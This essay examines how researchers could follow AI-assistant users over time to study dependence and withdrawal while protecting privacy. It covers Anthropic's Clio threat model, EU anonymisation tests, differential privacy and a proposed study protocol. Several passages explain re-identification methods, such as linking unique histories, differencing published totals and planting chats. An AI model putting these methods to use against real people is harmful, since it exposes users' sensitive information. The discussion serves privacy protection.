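Researchers have to link Ruth's records over six months to find out whether she withdrew from her friends. Clio's research results leave out the link between conversations and accounts, but a longitudinal study needs it. The study's researchers don't have to read her chats if they store only a model's labels, but a long enough series of labels can identify one person even if each label reveals little.

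### What Anthropic guards against

In August 2026 Anthropic published a privacy threat model, which describes the attacks that Clio's results must withstand when Anthropic shares them with outside researchers. It lists four harms. An attacker might link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy, or infer a sensitive fact about someone that is not stated in the data, such as a serious illness. An attacker might also expose the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation, or uncover an organisation's private plans. Learning that some Claude users are job hunting doesn't count as a harm, because that is true of millions of people and exposes none of them.

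Anthropic assumes the attacker is a "motivated intruder", an idea from the UK's privacy regulator. This is a competent person who wants to identify someone in the released data and will use any public resource to do so. Anthropic also assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works. The intruder can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people would matter little if the cluster were about swimming, but much more if it were about ending a relationship.

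Anthropic checks each release against three tests from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft in July, with public consultation open until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). "No record isolation" means that no combination of attributes in the data belongs to only one person. "No linkage" means that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. "No inference" means that nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

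Researchers can still publish general findings under the inference test. Suppose a study finds that people who talk to an assistant every night see less of their friends. Ruth's sister might conclude that this is probably true of Ruth, but she could have concluded the same if Ruth had never been in the study, so the data would pass. If data fail a test, somebody must still examine whether an attacker could really single a person out.

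An attacker might also try to combine several studies. Anthropic considers this ineffective because each study has its own random sample and time window. This is a good argument when the samples are separate. If each study had a 5% chance of including a given user, the chance of finding that user in both of two studies would be 1 in 400, and in all of twelve it would be practically zero. The argument doesn't apply to a panel, which includes the same people every month. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it would revisit the question if it ever supported longitudinal research.

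Following the same people would weaken another of Anthropic's arguments. An attacker could plant conversations to push a target's chats into a small, revealing cluster. Anthropic thinks this is far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because the attacker wouldn't know when chats were being sampled and most planted chats would never be sampled. A year-long study would give the attacker a year to try. If it followed accounts rather than sampling chats, everything the attacker typed into a single enrolled account could enter the study.

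The threat model also assumes that the intruder knows only what a member of the public could reasonably find out. Ruth's flatmate knows more, including when she changed jobs and roughly when she stopped going out. Those dates could be enough to recognise Ruth in a dated history of conversations, though they would be little help with a single undated one. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people a privacy assessment may need to consider, depending on how likely they are to get hold of the data.

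### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results of its three pilot studies, Anthropic gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab and asked them to identify users or otherwise break the threat model. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. They identified nobody and found no violation.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since the team couldn't connect the project to any identifiable person or organisation. But besides raising its minimum group sizes, Anthropic plans to change how Clio writes descriptions and to test future data with the team's linking method before releasing that data.

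This is decent evidence that the released clusters were safe. One of the studies, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), was about how people feel while using Claude, so the clusters weren't all on dull subjects. A team with more time might still have succeeded. The audit also didn't test whether linked histories would be safe to release, because none of the clusters contained one. The distinctive phrases remained despite instructions to leave out private information, presumably because a tool's wording isn't private. A sequence of dates could remain for the same reason.

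### Why a history is easier to recognise

Suppose researchers put a million users into one of four categories each month, according to how much they rely on an assistant. If the categories are equally common, each contains 250,000 people, which is plenty to hide in. But over twelve months there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible histories, nearly 17 for every user. If all histories were equally likely, the chance that nobody else shared a given user's history would be

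(1 − 1/16,777,216)^999,999 ≈ 0.94

Most of the loss of privacy happens in the last few months:

| Months of data | Possible histories | Other users expected to share a given history | Users with a unique history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 250,000 | 0% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 244 | 0% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 0.06 | 94% |

Most people's habits don't change at random every month, so real histories are spread much less evenly. Suppose instead that each user has a 90% chance of staying in the same category from one month to the next, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. About 31% of users then never change category, and each of them shares a history with some 78,000 others. Fewer than 2% of all users have a unique history, but about 88% of those who change category at least four times do. The people whose reliance fluctuates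 most are the easiest to recognise, and researchers studying change over time would want to include them.

If Ruth moved up a category in February and again in April, and stayed there, she would share her history with about 108 other people. Adding her age group and region would remove most of the protection this gives her. With ten age groups and twenty regions, all equally common, the expected number of other people who match her falls to about 0.5. The EDPB warns that larger records are more likely to be unique. It treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record, so storing each month on a separate line under the same identifier doesn't reduce this risk.

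A unique record identifies someone only when somebody matches it to outside information, which people often publish themselves. Someone might post on Reddit that they deleted an app in March, went back to it in May and gave it up again in August. An attacker who found the matching history could then see that person's record for the other months. The EDPB gives a similar example with location data. An app removes its users' names but keeps each person's movements together, and one track shows somebody in one building every night and in a second building every working day, probably their home and workplace.

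Researchers could keep individual histories on the company's servers and publish only totals. That would protect people much better against outsiders, though totals can also give someone away. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and the five in one team €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Similarly, suppose a study reports that 41 of its 400 participants were severely dependent in May, then revises this to 40 of 399 after one person withdraws. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this person was severely dependent.

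The histories would also remain inside the company. Anthropic's threat model doesn't cover its internal use of Clio, its general handling of user data or the security of its systems. A longitudinal study could therefore meet every requirement for published results and still create a file that would do serious damage if it leaked.

### Rare cases disappear first

Researchers usually protect privacy in published results by withholding figures for small groups, but these are often the groups a study of harm is meant to find. Suppose researchers follow 100,000 people, and 150 of them show heightened attachment to the assistant, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15%. Over six months, 30 of the 150 get worse. If the researchers withhold figures for groups of fewer than 50 accounts (an invented threshold), they can report the 150 users who showed heightened attachment but not the 30 who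 got worse.

If each of them lost two and a half evenings a week with friends, as Ruth did, the average for the whole panel would fall by only 0.00075 evenings a week.

For a group that makes up a share p of users to reach a minimum of m accounts, a study has to follow about

N = m ÷ p

people. The 30 who got worse are 0.03% of the panel, so a minimum of 50 calls for about 167,000 participants. Raising the minimum to 500 would push that to nearly 1.7 million. A large AI company could follow that many users, but it would have to hold linked records on far more people in order to describe the same rare problem safely.

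The same rule would remove unusual histories. In the more realistic version of the million-user example, a minimum of 50 would suppress everyone who changed category three or more times, about 9% of users. Researchers could merge small groups to reach the minimum, but combining people who got steadily worse with people who had one bad month would obscure the difference the study was meant to detect.

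Lowering the minimum group size would expose people who are already easier to pick out. The EDPB notes that totals are especially likely to reveal individual records when those records are outliers. Withholding a small group's figures doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures in its threat model, but a study that published such tables every month would give an attacker many more chances to work out the withheld figures.

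### Health data and long retention

Linking a chat history to outcomes outside the chat makes the record more useful but also more dangerous. European law treats health data as a special category that a company may process only under specific exemptions, such as explicit consent. A depression score is clearly health data, and a classifier's label for signs of depression may well be too. The EDPB says that a company needs an exemption even to anonymize such data. It also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company can't process the ordinary and special parts of a dataset separately, it must treat the whole dataset as special. Adding one depression questionnaire to a year of ordinary chat labels could therefore bring all of them under the stricter rules.

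Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital can still identify its patients, but the institute may be unable to, so whether the data it holds are anonymous has to be judged from the institute's position. Similarly, an AI company that gave stripped-down histories to a university could still be responsible for personal data on its own servers. Data that a company uses to evaluate or influence a specific person are not anonymous, so the company couldn't use Ruth's record to offer her help and also claim that the record was anonymous.

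A week's sample can be deleted after the analysis, but a panel study has to keep a way to link each person's records until the last survey. If the chance of a breach were 1% a year, it would be about 5% over five years. The EDPB describes a research institute that has excellent security but still accounts for the possibility that human error or hacking could cause a leak over a long period. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so records that are safe today may not be safe by the end of a long study.

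The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody will want to identify people in a dataset. Motives are hard to assess and can change, and outside circumstances may force an organisation to identify someone or hand over data that make identification possible.

### Chat logs in court

A researcher who promises to delete participants' records on a certain date may be unable to keep that promise, because a court can order the records kept. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. For part of 2025, a US court order in that case required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those of people with no part in the dispute. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the obligation ended on 26 September, but the newspaper still wanted the company to keep a set of data from April to September.

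In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI had offered to search the sample and provide only conversations involving the publishers' work, but the court didn't require this. It considered privacy protected well enough because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order governed the use of the material. It also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

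The same safeguards would protect people less well in a panel study, which would consist entirely of long series of each person's conversations. The 20 million conversations were at most about one in a thousand of those OpenAI held. If the sample was random, someone with 500 chats would more likely than not have none in it, and very few people would have a long series.

Deleting logs can also cause legal trouble. In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs. This is only an allegation, but it gives companies a reason to hesitate before deleting anything that might become evidence.

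In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a California judge ordered the user's logs to be made public on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on weapons. OpenAI had objected to the release, citing Canadian privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that the company hadn't shown that the act applied to ChatGPT.

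The Tumbler Ridge case does not show that a court would publish Ruth's chats. The case is extreme, the press had already reported many of the conversations, and no individual had asserted a privacy interest. But the user had described struggling with her mental health, and the judge treated ChatGPT's replies to her as a central issue. In a lawsuit about psychological harm, the most intimate parts of a log may be the most relevant.

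People bringing such lawsuits would want the data from a good longitudinal study, because it would record which users got worse, when, and which model they were using. Companies therefore have a selfish reason not to run one, even if the reason they give for not tracking wellbeing is respect for privacy.

### Whether companies should look

There are still serious reasons to object to tracking. Someone who tells an assistant about a miserable evening hasn't asked anyone to score their loneliness. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who allege that third-party companies review conversations without consent. Two people's complaint can't show how most users feel, and automated labelling is less intrusive than a stranger reading the chat. But Tamkin and colleagues recognised that some people might find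 even Clio invasive and so trust AI assistants less. Government access to data also came up when they consulted civil-liberties and privacy experts.

Tracking can also be paternalistic. A retired man who gives up his bridge club for evenings with an assistant might count as withdrawn, although he never much liked bridge. This objection is much stronger against intervention than against research, because a company that nudges him back to the club substitutes its judgement for his, while a study that records the change leaves him free to live as he likes.

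The most worrying possibility is that tracking stops people from seeking help. Most of the young Americans in the RAND survey who took mental health problems to a chatbot hadn't told anyone they trusted. If they stopped confiding in a chatbot because its maker was monitoring their mood, some might confide in nobody. The logs would also understate distress, because some distressed people would keep quiet. The number of people put off would have to be measured, and it probably depends a lot on whether they had chosen to take part.

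Not following users can also harm them. If nobody connects Ruth's conversations or asks about her life, nobody will notice her withdrawal. Drug companies have to keep monitoring medicines after approval because trials miss slow or rare harms, and an assistant that millions of people use every night could plausibly cause both kinds. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for sharing usage data in general, warning that sharing none leaves the world "navigating this technological change blind".

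Supporters of tracking can also point out that companies already link accounts to enforce their rules, for example to catch spammers, so they can't credibly object to all linking. Anthropic links accounts in safety investigations, and OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before the attack. Users therefore already bear some of the risk of linked records, but nobody is using those records to find out whether the product is good for them.

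This doesn't allow the company to use the link however it likes. Investigators look closely at accounts that may have broken the rules, whereas a wellbeing study would score people who had done nothing wrong, on a far more personal subject. Someone could reasonably accept being investigated for rule-breaking but refuse to be part of the study.

Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond well. When OpenAI banned the shooter's account, it didn't alert the police, and she opened another. Its chief executive later apologised for not alerting them. It's even less clear what a company should do about someone who is slowly losing touch with friends. Researchers who found that a participant was in danger might be unable to reach her because her records had been anonymised to protect her. They would have to decide beforehand whether anyone could link a record back to a name, and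 tell participants before they joined.

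## Study designs that expose users less

To find out whether Ruth withdrew from her friends, a study needs a record of her chats, some account of her life and a way to link the two. No single person has to hold all of this, and readers of the results need only a few totals. Researchers have at least five ways to reduce what they collect, keep or publish, and can combine several.

| Design | What it can answer | Who sees what | Who is missing | Main cost |
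|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consented panel, with surveys linked to automated labels and no text kept | Whether use, social contact and symptoms changed together | Researchers see labels and answers but no chats | People who refuse or drop out | Payments to participants; nobody can redo a bad label |
| Data donation | How use developed before the study began | Researchers usually receive the chats | People unwilling to share their chats | Staff time and secure storage |
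| Linkage in a secure environment that releases only totals | How common a change is across all users | Approved researchers analyse individual records but take away only totals | Few users, but most of life outside the chat | Special infrastructure and slow reviews |
| User-level differential privacy | How many people changed, within a known margin | Readers see totals with random noise added | Very small groups, which the noise hides | A limited number of questions |
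| Measurement on the user's device | Use of several apps, and contact with other people | Researchers see a summary from each device, or only a total | People with old phones or no wish to install an app | Software, and sometimes far larger samples |

### What each design gives up

The consented panel can answer the most questions, because researchers ask participants about their lives and link the answers to their use of the assistant. A classifier labels each chat and the researchers keep only the labels, as OpenAI did with its voice users. Monthly totals would be enough to show whether Ruth's emotional chats became more frequent before or after she stopped seeing her friends, and they would be harder than a list of dates to match with something she had posted online. The main weakness is that people choose whether to join, and someone who hides their chatbot use from their family may not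 want a university to have a record of it.

With data donation, a person who joins a study in June can hand over their chats from January, giving researchers a baseline without advance planning. The donation covers only the chats, so the participant would still have to remember in June how often they saw their friends in January. The export also contains what the participant wrote about those friends, who never agreed to take part. Software on the participant's own computer could label the chats and show them the labels before they send them, which would give researchers the history without the text.

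A secure environment is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyse records but can't copy them out. A study there could cover nearly every user, which would make rare problems easier to study. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out how large platforms must share data with researchers, lists conditions for such systems. The operator must give each researcher their own login, limit them to the approved data and keep logs of what they do. It must also provide enough computing power for the project, which matters here because labelling millions of chats takes a lot of it.

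These controls protect users from careless or dishonest researchers, but not from the company that holds the records. A study of every user would also include people who never agreed to it. Including them may be acceptable when counting how often people use an assistant, but it is much harder to justify when estimating who is depressed.

Analyzing chats on the user's phone instead of on a server adds little protection if the company keeps the chats anyway. On-phone analysis makes more sense for information the company doesn't have, such as time spent in other companies' assistants or a diary of evenings with friends. An app could reduce all this to one answer a year, such as whether the person's reliance rose while their social contact fell, and delete the rest.

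### One count or fifty-two

Differential privacy, which Urania applies to single conversations, can also protect everything a person contributes to a study. This user-level version uses the same definition, but the two datasets it compares differ by all of one person's chats, labels and survey answers.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including Ruth's record can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without her record. Suppose her sister knows everyone else's data and thinks there is an even chance that Ruth's reliance rose. After seeing the published count of people whose reliance rose, her sister could be at most 73% sure that Ruth's did.

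For a count, the usual way to achieve this is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak there. Its standard deviation is

√2 × Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that one person can change the results. A person can change a single count of users whose reliance rose by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

If the researchers instead publish a count every week for a year, Ruth could appear in all 52, so Δ is 52 and each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 74. Equivalently, separate releases about the same people share one privacy budget, and each week gets only 1/52 of it. If reliance has risen for 200 people, the typical error is under 1% for the single count and 37% for each weekly count.

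| What the researchers publish (ε = 1) | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One count for the year | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| 52 weekly counts, simple accounting | 74 | 37% |
| 52 weekly counts, tighter accounting | 39 | 19% |
| One count for the year, with noise added on each of 100,000 phones | 303 | 152% |

The tighter accounting uses Gaussian noise and allows δ to be one in a million instead of zero, which roughly halves the error. Researchers can reduce the error far more by first calculating each person's trend and then publishing only the number of people whose reliance rose.

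A single yearly count can't show whether the increases followed a new model in May. To keep some information about timing, researchers could count each person only in the month when their reliance first rose. Each person then appears in only one of the twelve monthly counts, so each count still needs noise of only 1.4. If 200 cases were spread evenly over the year, each month would have about 17, with a typical error of 8%.

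This method also lets researchers report on groups that an aggregation threshold would hide. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, 30 people with heightened attachment got worse, and a minimum group size of 50 would have suppressed that figure. With ε = 1, researchers could publish it with a typical error of under 5%. Chance differences in who was in the study would add a larger error, typically five or six people.

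Differential privacy doesn't correct the labels if a classifier got those 30 people wrong. Someone also has to choose ε and decide how to divide the privacy budget among questions. The guarantee covers only what the researchers publish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't address the risks of collecting so much data in one place.

Adding noise on each phone would reduce that risk. With ε = 1, a phone could report the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time, so even the company couldn't be sure about any one person. Researchers know how many false answers to expect and can subtract them. But among 100,000 phones, random variation would still leave a typical error of about 303 cases, so a count of 200 would be useless. With 10 million phones and 20,000 cases, the error would be about 15%.

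Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, can avoid this problem. Several computers calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual answers, so the total needs little more noise than a central count. Liu and colleagues list this technique and adding noise on each device as directions for future work on chatbot conversations.

### Urania and its successor

Liu and colleagues tested Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, against a simplified, unprotected version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics the unprotected version found. At the strictest, it captured 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

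Even Urania's strictest setting gave fairly loose privacy protection, with an ε of 4 for a single conversation, not counting the privacy loss from choosing keywords. A language model rated Urania's summaries better than the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. However, when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good.

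Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Urania may therefore be reasonable for learning about common subjects but poor for finding an unusual pattern of dependence. A study that follows people would need to protect all of a user's conversations together and update the results as new conversations arrive, and Liu and colleagues describe both as open problems.

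Google researchers have since developed a more structured system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). They start from the questions analysts want to answer and work out which attributes of a conversation matter. A model sorts each conversation into categories, and the system publishes a synthetic table, whose invented rows have roughly the same statistics as the real ones. On factual questions about the WildChat conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative.

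SHIP could show how often late-night chats are also about loneliness, which separate clusters can't. But its privacy guarantee again covers one record, and in these tests a record was a conversation. If each record were a person's whole year, the same guarantee would protect the person. Summarising the year well would be difficult, since Chen and colleagues found that questions about long sequences of changing topics remained hard for the system. Researchers who already know which change they are looking for would probably do better to label it for each person and publish a noisy count.

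### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

The company that holds the data usually decides which questions anyone uses it to answer. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies using Clio: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

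The work began in February. Each group proposed research questions and turned them into a fixed set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's researchers helped with the wording, and the groups tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the actual conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions.

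Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude conversations, while METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool. The groups never saw a conversation. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They removed or redacted clusters containing 3% to 4.3% of each group's conversations, as well as one of Oxford's questions. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

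Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that might help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method but had no say over the findings. These limits protected the researchers, and Anthropic also published the data they received. But Anthropic chose the groups, all of which it already knew, paid for the runs and made the final decision about what to share. A group that it didn't know or trust could not have insisted on a study.

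Anthropic published its account in August, when Oxford and METR were still finishing their papers, and described the process as slow and resource intensive. Its researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Practising on WildChat helped only partly, since it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.

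Oxford's early results relate most closely to wellbeing. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have cheered users up, or Claude may have replied more warmly to users who were already cheerful.

None of the three studies could have shown whether a person had changed. Each used its own random sample, and the results counted conversations without showing which came from the same user. If one of Ruth's chats had been in Stanford's sample and another in Oxford's, neither group could have known. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a new Claude model came out, so METR could compare use of the two models but couldn't tell how any one person's use had changed.

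To study change over time, Anthropic would have to sample accounts instead of conversations, have Claude answer each question about all of a person's conversations over the period, and count people in the results. The last step would be easy because the current system already counts answers to multiple-choice questions, but the first two would need a change of policy.

### What the law lets researchers ask for

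In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to request ChatGPT data without an invitation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on the largest. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA. The extra duties apply from January 2027.

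A researcher who wants non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern a risk to society or a company's efforts to reduce one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental wellbeing among these risks, so a study of dependence could qualify.

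The European Commission's rules on data access list individual users' engagement histories as an example of what researchers may request. These histories could show how a person's use developed. The rules also list the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. If the company assigned the versions at random, the results could give researchers causal evidence without a new trial.

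The researcher applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The regulator can take longer if it gives reasons, and it can require the researcher to work in a secure environment. The company may ask for changes to the request, for example because it doesn't have the data, but commercial considerations don't automatically entitle it to refuse.

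It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that people mostly use ChatGPT in other ways, but argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might not be able to access conversations like Ruth's, which don't involve searching the web.

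More basically, researchers can request only data that exist. If OpenAI has never asked a group of users how often they see their friends, it has no answers to share. Regulators and researchers will also have little opportunity to check a company's objection to a request, according to an analysis by Tech Policy Press. Researchers may therefore make the best use of the DSA by recruiting their own panel, surveying its members and, with their consent, requesting their histories. The rules allow for researchers combining a company's data with data from elsewhere, though nobody can have tested this with ChatGPT before January.

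The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts.

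The report counts referrals, not people. The number could rise because more users were in crisis, because the company had more users or because it had become better at recognising a crisis. The report doesn't cover what happened to anyone afterwards. It must contain only the listed information and no personal information about users. That protects their privacy, but it also prevents a company from adding, say, the number of people it referred again six months later. The legislature could require that total without asking for anyone's name.

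California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). SB 1119, a bill on children and companion chatbots, passed the state Assembly on 31 August (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*). An earlier version required annual independent audits, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. An audit can check whether a company has the required safeguards, but finding out whether children fare better with them requires following the children.

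Neither the DSA's access rules nor SB 243 requires a company to measure how its users fare over time, and a company can currently comply with both laws without surveying anyone more than once. But the DSA does require OpenAI to assess risks to mental wellbeing, and a regulator could reasonably ask how it did so without following any users.

### A protocol for one year

A company and a university could combine several of these designs to test whether an assistant makes some people more reliant on it and less sociable. The figures in this protocol are illustrative, and a real study would set them after a small trial run.

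**Cohort.** The company invites adults at random from all its accounts. It sends extra invitations to people who opened an account in the past week, because their use has had little time to affect their lives. It doesn't select people for a day of heavy use, because their use would probably fall afterwards anyway. If 5% accept, 600,000 invitations produce 30,000 participants, of whom perhaps 20,000 will finish. The company publishes broad totals comparing the people who joined with those it invited, on measures such as account age.

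The study includes a randomised trial of a change the company already plans to make, such as a default reminder to take a break in the evening. Half the participants get it at the start of the third month and the rest after the study ends. With 10,000 people completing the study in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference in average loneliness of about 0.04 standard deviations.

Participants consent separately to the surveys, the automated labelling and the possibility that their assistant will behave differently from other people's. The invitation explains in plain words when a clinician might contact participants and that a court could order the study to hand over records. People can refuse the labelling and still answer the surveys, which keeps some of the more private users in the study. The university asks everyone to confirm their consent after six months, because by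 then many will have forgotten what they agreed to. Anyone who leaves before the results come out can have their records deleted.

Each month, participants complete a five-minute survey about how many evenings they spent with friends or family in the past two weeks, how much they rely on the assistant, which other assistants they use, and events such as a bereavement, a new job or a break-up. Every three months, they complete the PHQ-8 for depression, the ULS-8 for loneliness and a dependence scale with separate scores for loss of control and harm to other parts of life. A smaller group keeps a diary for one week in every eight.

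One in ten participants takes the monthly survey only in the first two and last two months. If monthly questions about friends prompt people to phone them, this group should have less contact with friends at the end of the year than the other participants.

A classifier that stays the same all year labels each chat, and the study keeps only monthly totals for each person. The researchers decide in advance to count a participant as getting worse if, between the first two months and the last two, their reliance rises by at least one of the four grades that Sharma and colleagues used and their evenings with other people fall by at least half. A fall from three evenings a week to one a fortnight, like Ruth's, would easily qualify. The same fall in someone nursing a dying parent would also qualify, but random assignment should put about as many such people in each group.

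In a linkage design, the company holds the chats and labels them, while the university collects the survey answers. Each uses a different random code for the same participant. An independent custodian, such as a national statistics office, keeps the key that matches the codes and joins the records in a secure environment. Neither the company nor the university sees the other's data, so the company never learns anyone's depression score. Researchers write their analysis code using made-up data, and the custodian runs it on the real records. The custodian destroys the key a month after the last survey and the joined records a year later, unless a court orders otherwise.

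The study publishes its results once, at the end, with user-level differential privacy and a total ε of 1. Half of this privacy budget is used to count the people in each trial group who got worse. Nobody belongs to both groups, so each count can use the full half, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 2.8. Five secondary counts, such as the number of people whose depression score rose by six points or more, share the other half. Their noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so they are useful only for outcomes that affect at least a few hundred people.

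Suppose 120 people got worse in the group without the reminder and 80 in the group with it. Chance alone would typically move the difference of 40 by about 14, and the privacy noise would raise this to about 15, so the study would lose very little precision on its main question. The much larger loss would be in exploration, because a researcher who noticed something unexpected after publication would have no privacy budget left to publish a count of it.

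**Stopping rule for participants at risk.** A clinician contacts any participant who asks for help, scores 20 or more on the PHQ-8, or scores at least six points above their first result on two questionnaires a fortnight apart. The custodian uses the key to identify the participant and gives the clinician their name and the reason for concern, but no chat labels. If 1% of the 30,000 participants score 20 or more at the start, calling those 300 people for an hour each would take one clinician about eight weeks. The study therefore needs several clinicians and should finish these calls before the trial begins.

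The clinician and the participant decide together whether the person should stay in the study. Someone who gets worse after the assistant changes can return to the old version, and the researchers still count them in their original group. If a person expresses suicidal thoughts in a chat, the company follows its usual safety procedure without waiting for a survey.

A participant who gradually sees less of their friends wouldn't trigger a call from a clinician, and probably shouldn't, since the call would be intrusive. Participants can instead choose at the start whether to receive a private chart of their own survey answers every three months. Seeing the chart might change what they do, so the researchers should record who chose to receive it.

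An independent board also compares the two groups three times during the trial, using exact figures inside the secure environment. It stops the trial if the difference in the number of people whose depression has clearly worsened reaches p < 0.001. With a threshold of p < 0.05, it would have about an 11% chance of stopping because of a random difference in a single outcome. The board can act sooner if a suicide attempt or hospital admission seems connected to the change. If it stops the trial, the company gives everyone the version that appears safer, and the clinicians continue their follow-up until the end of the year.
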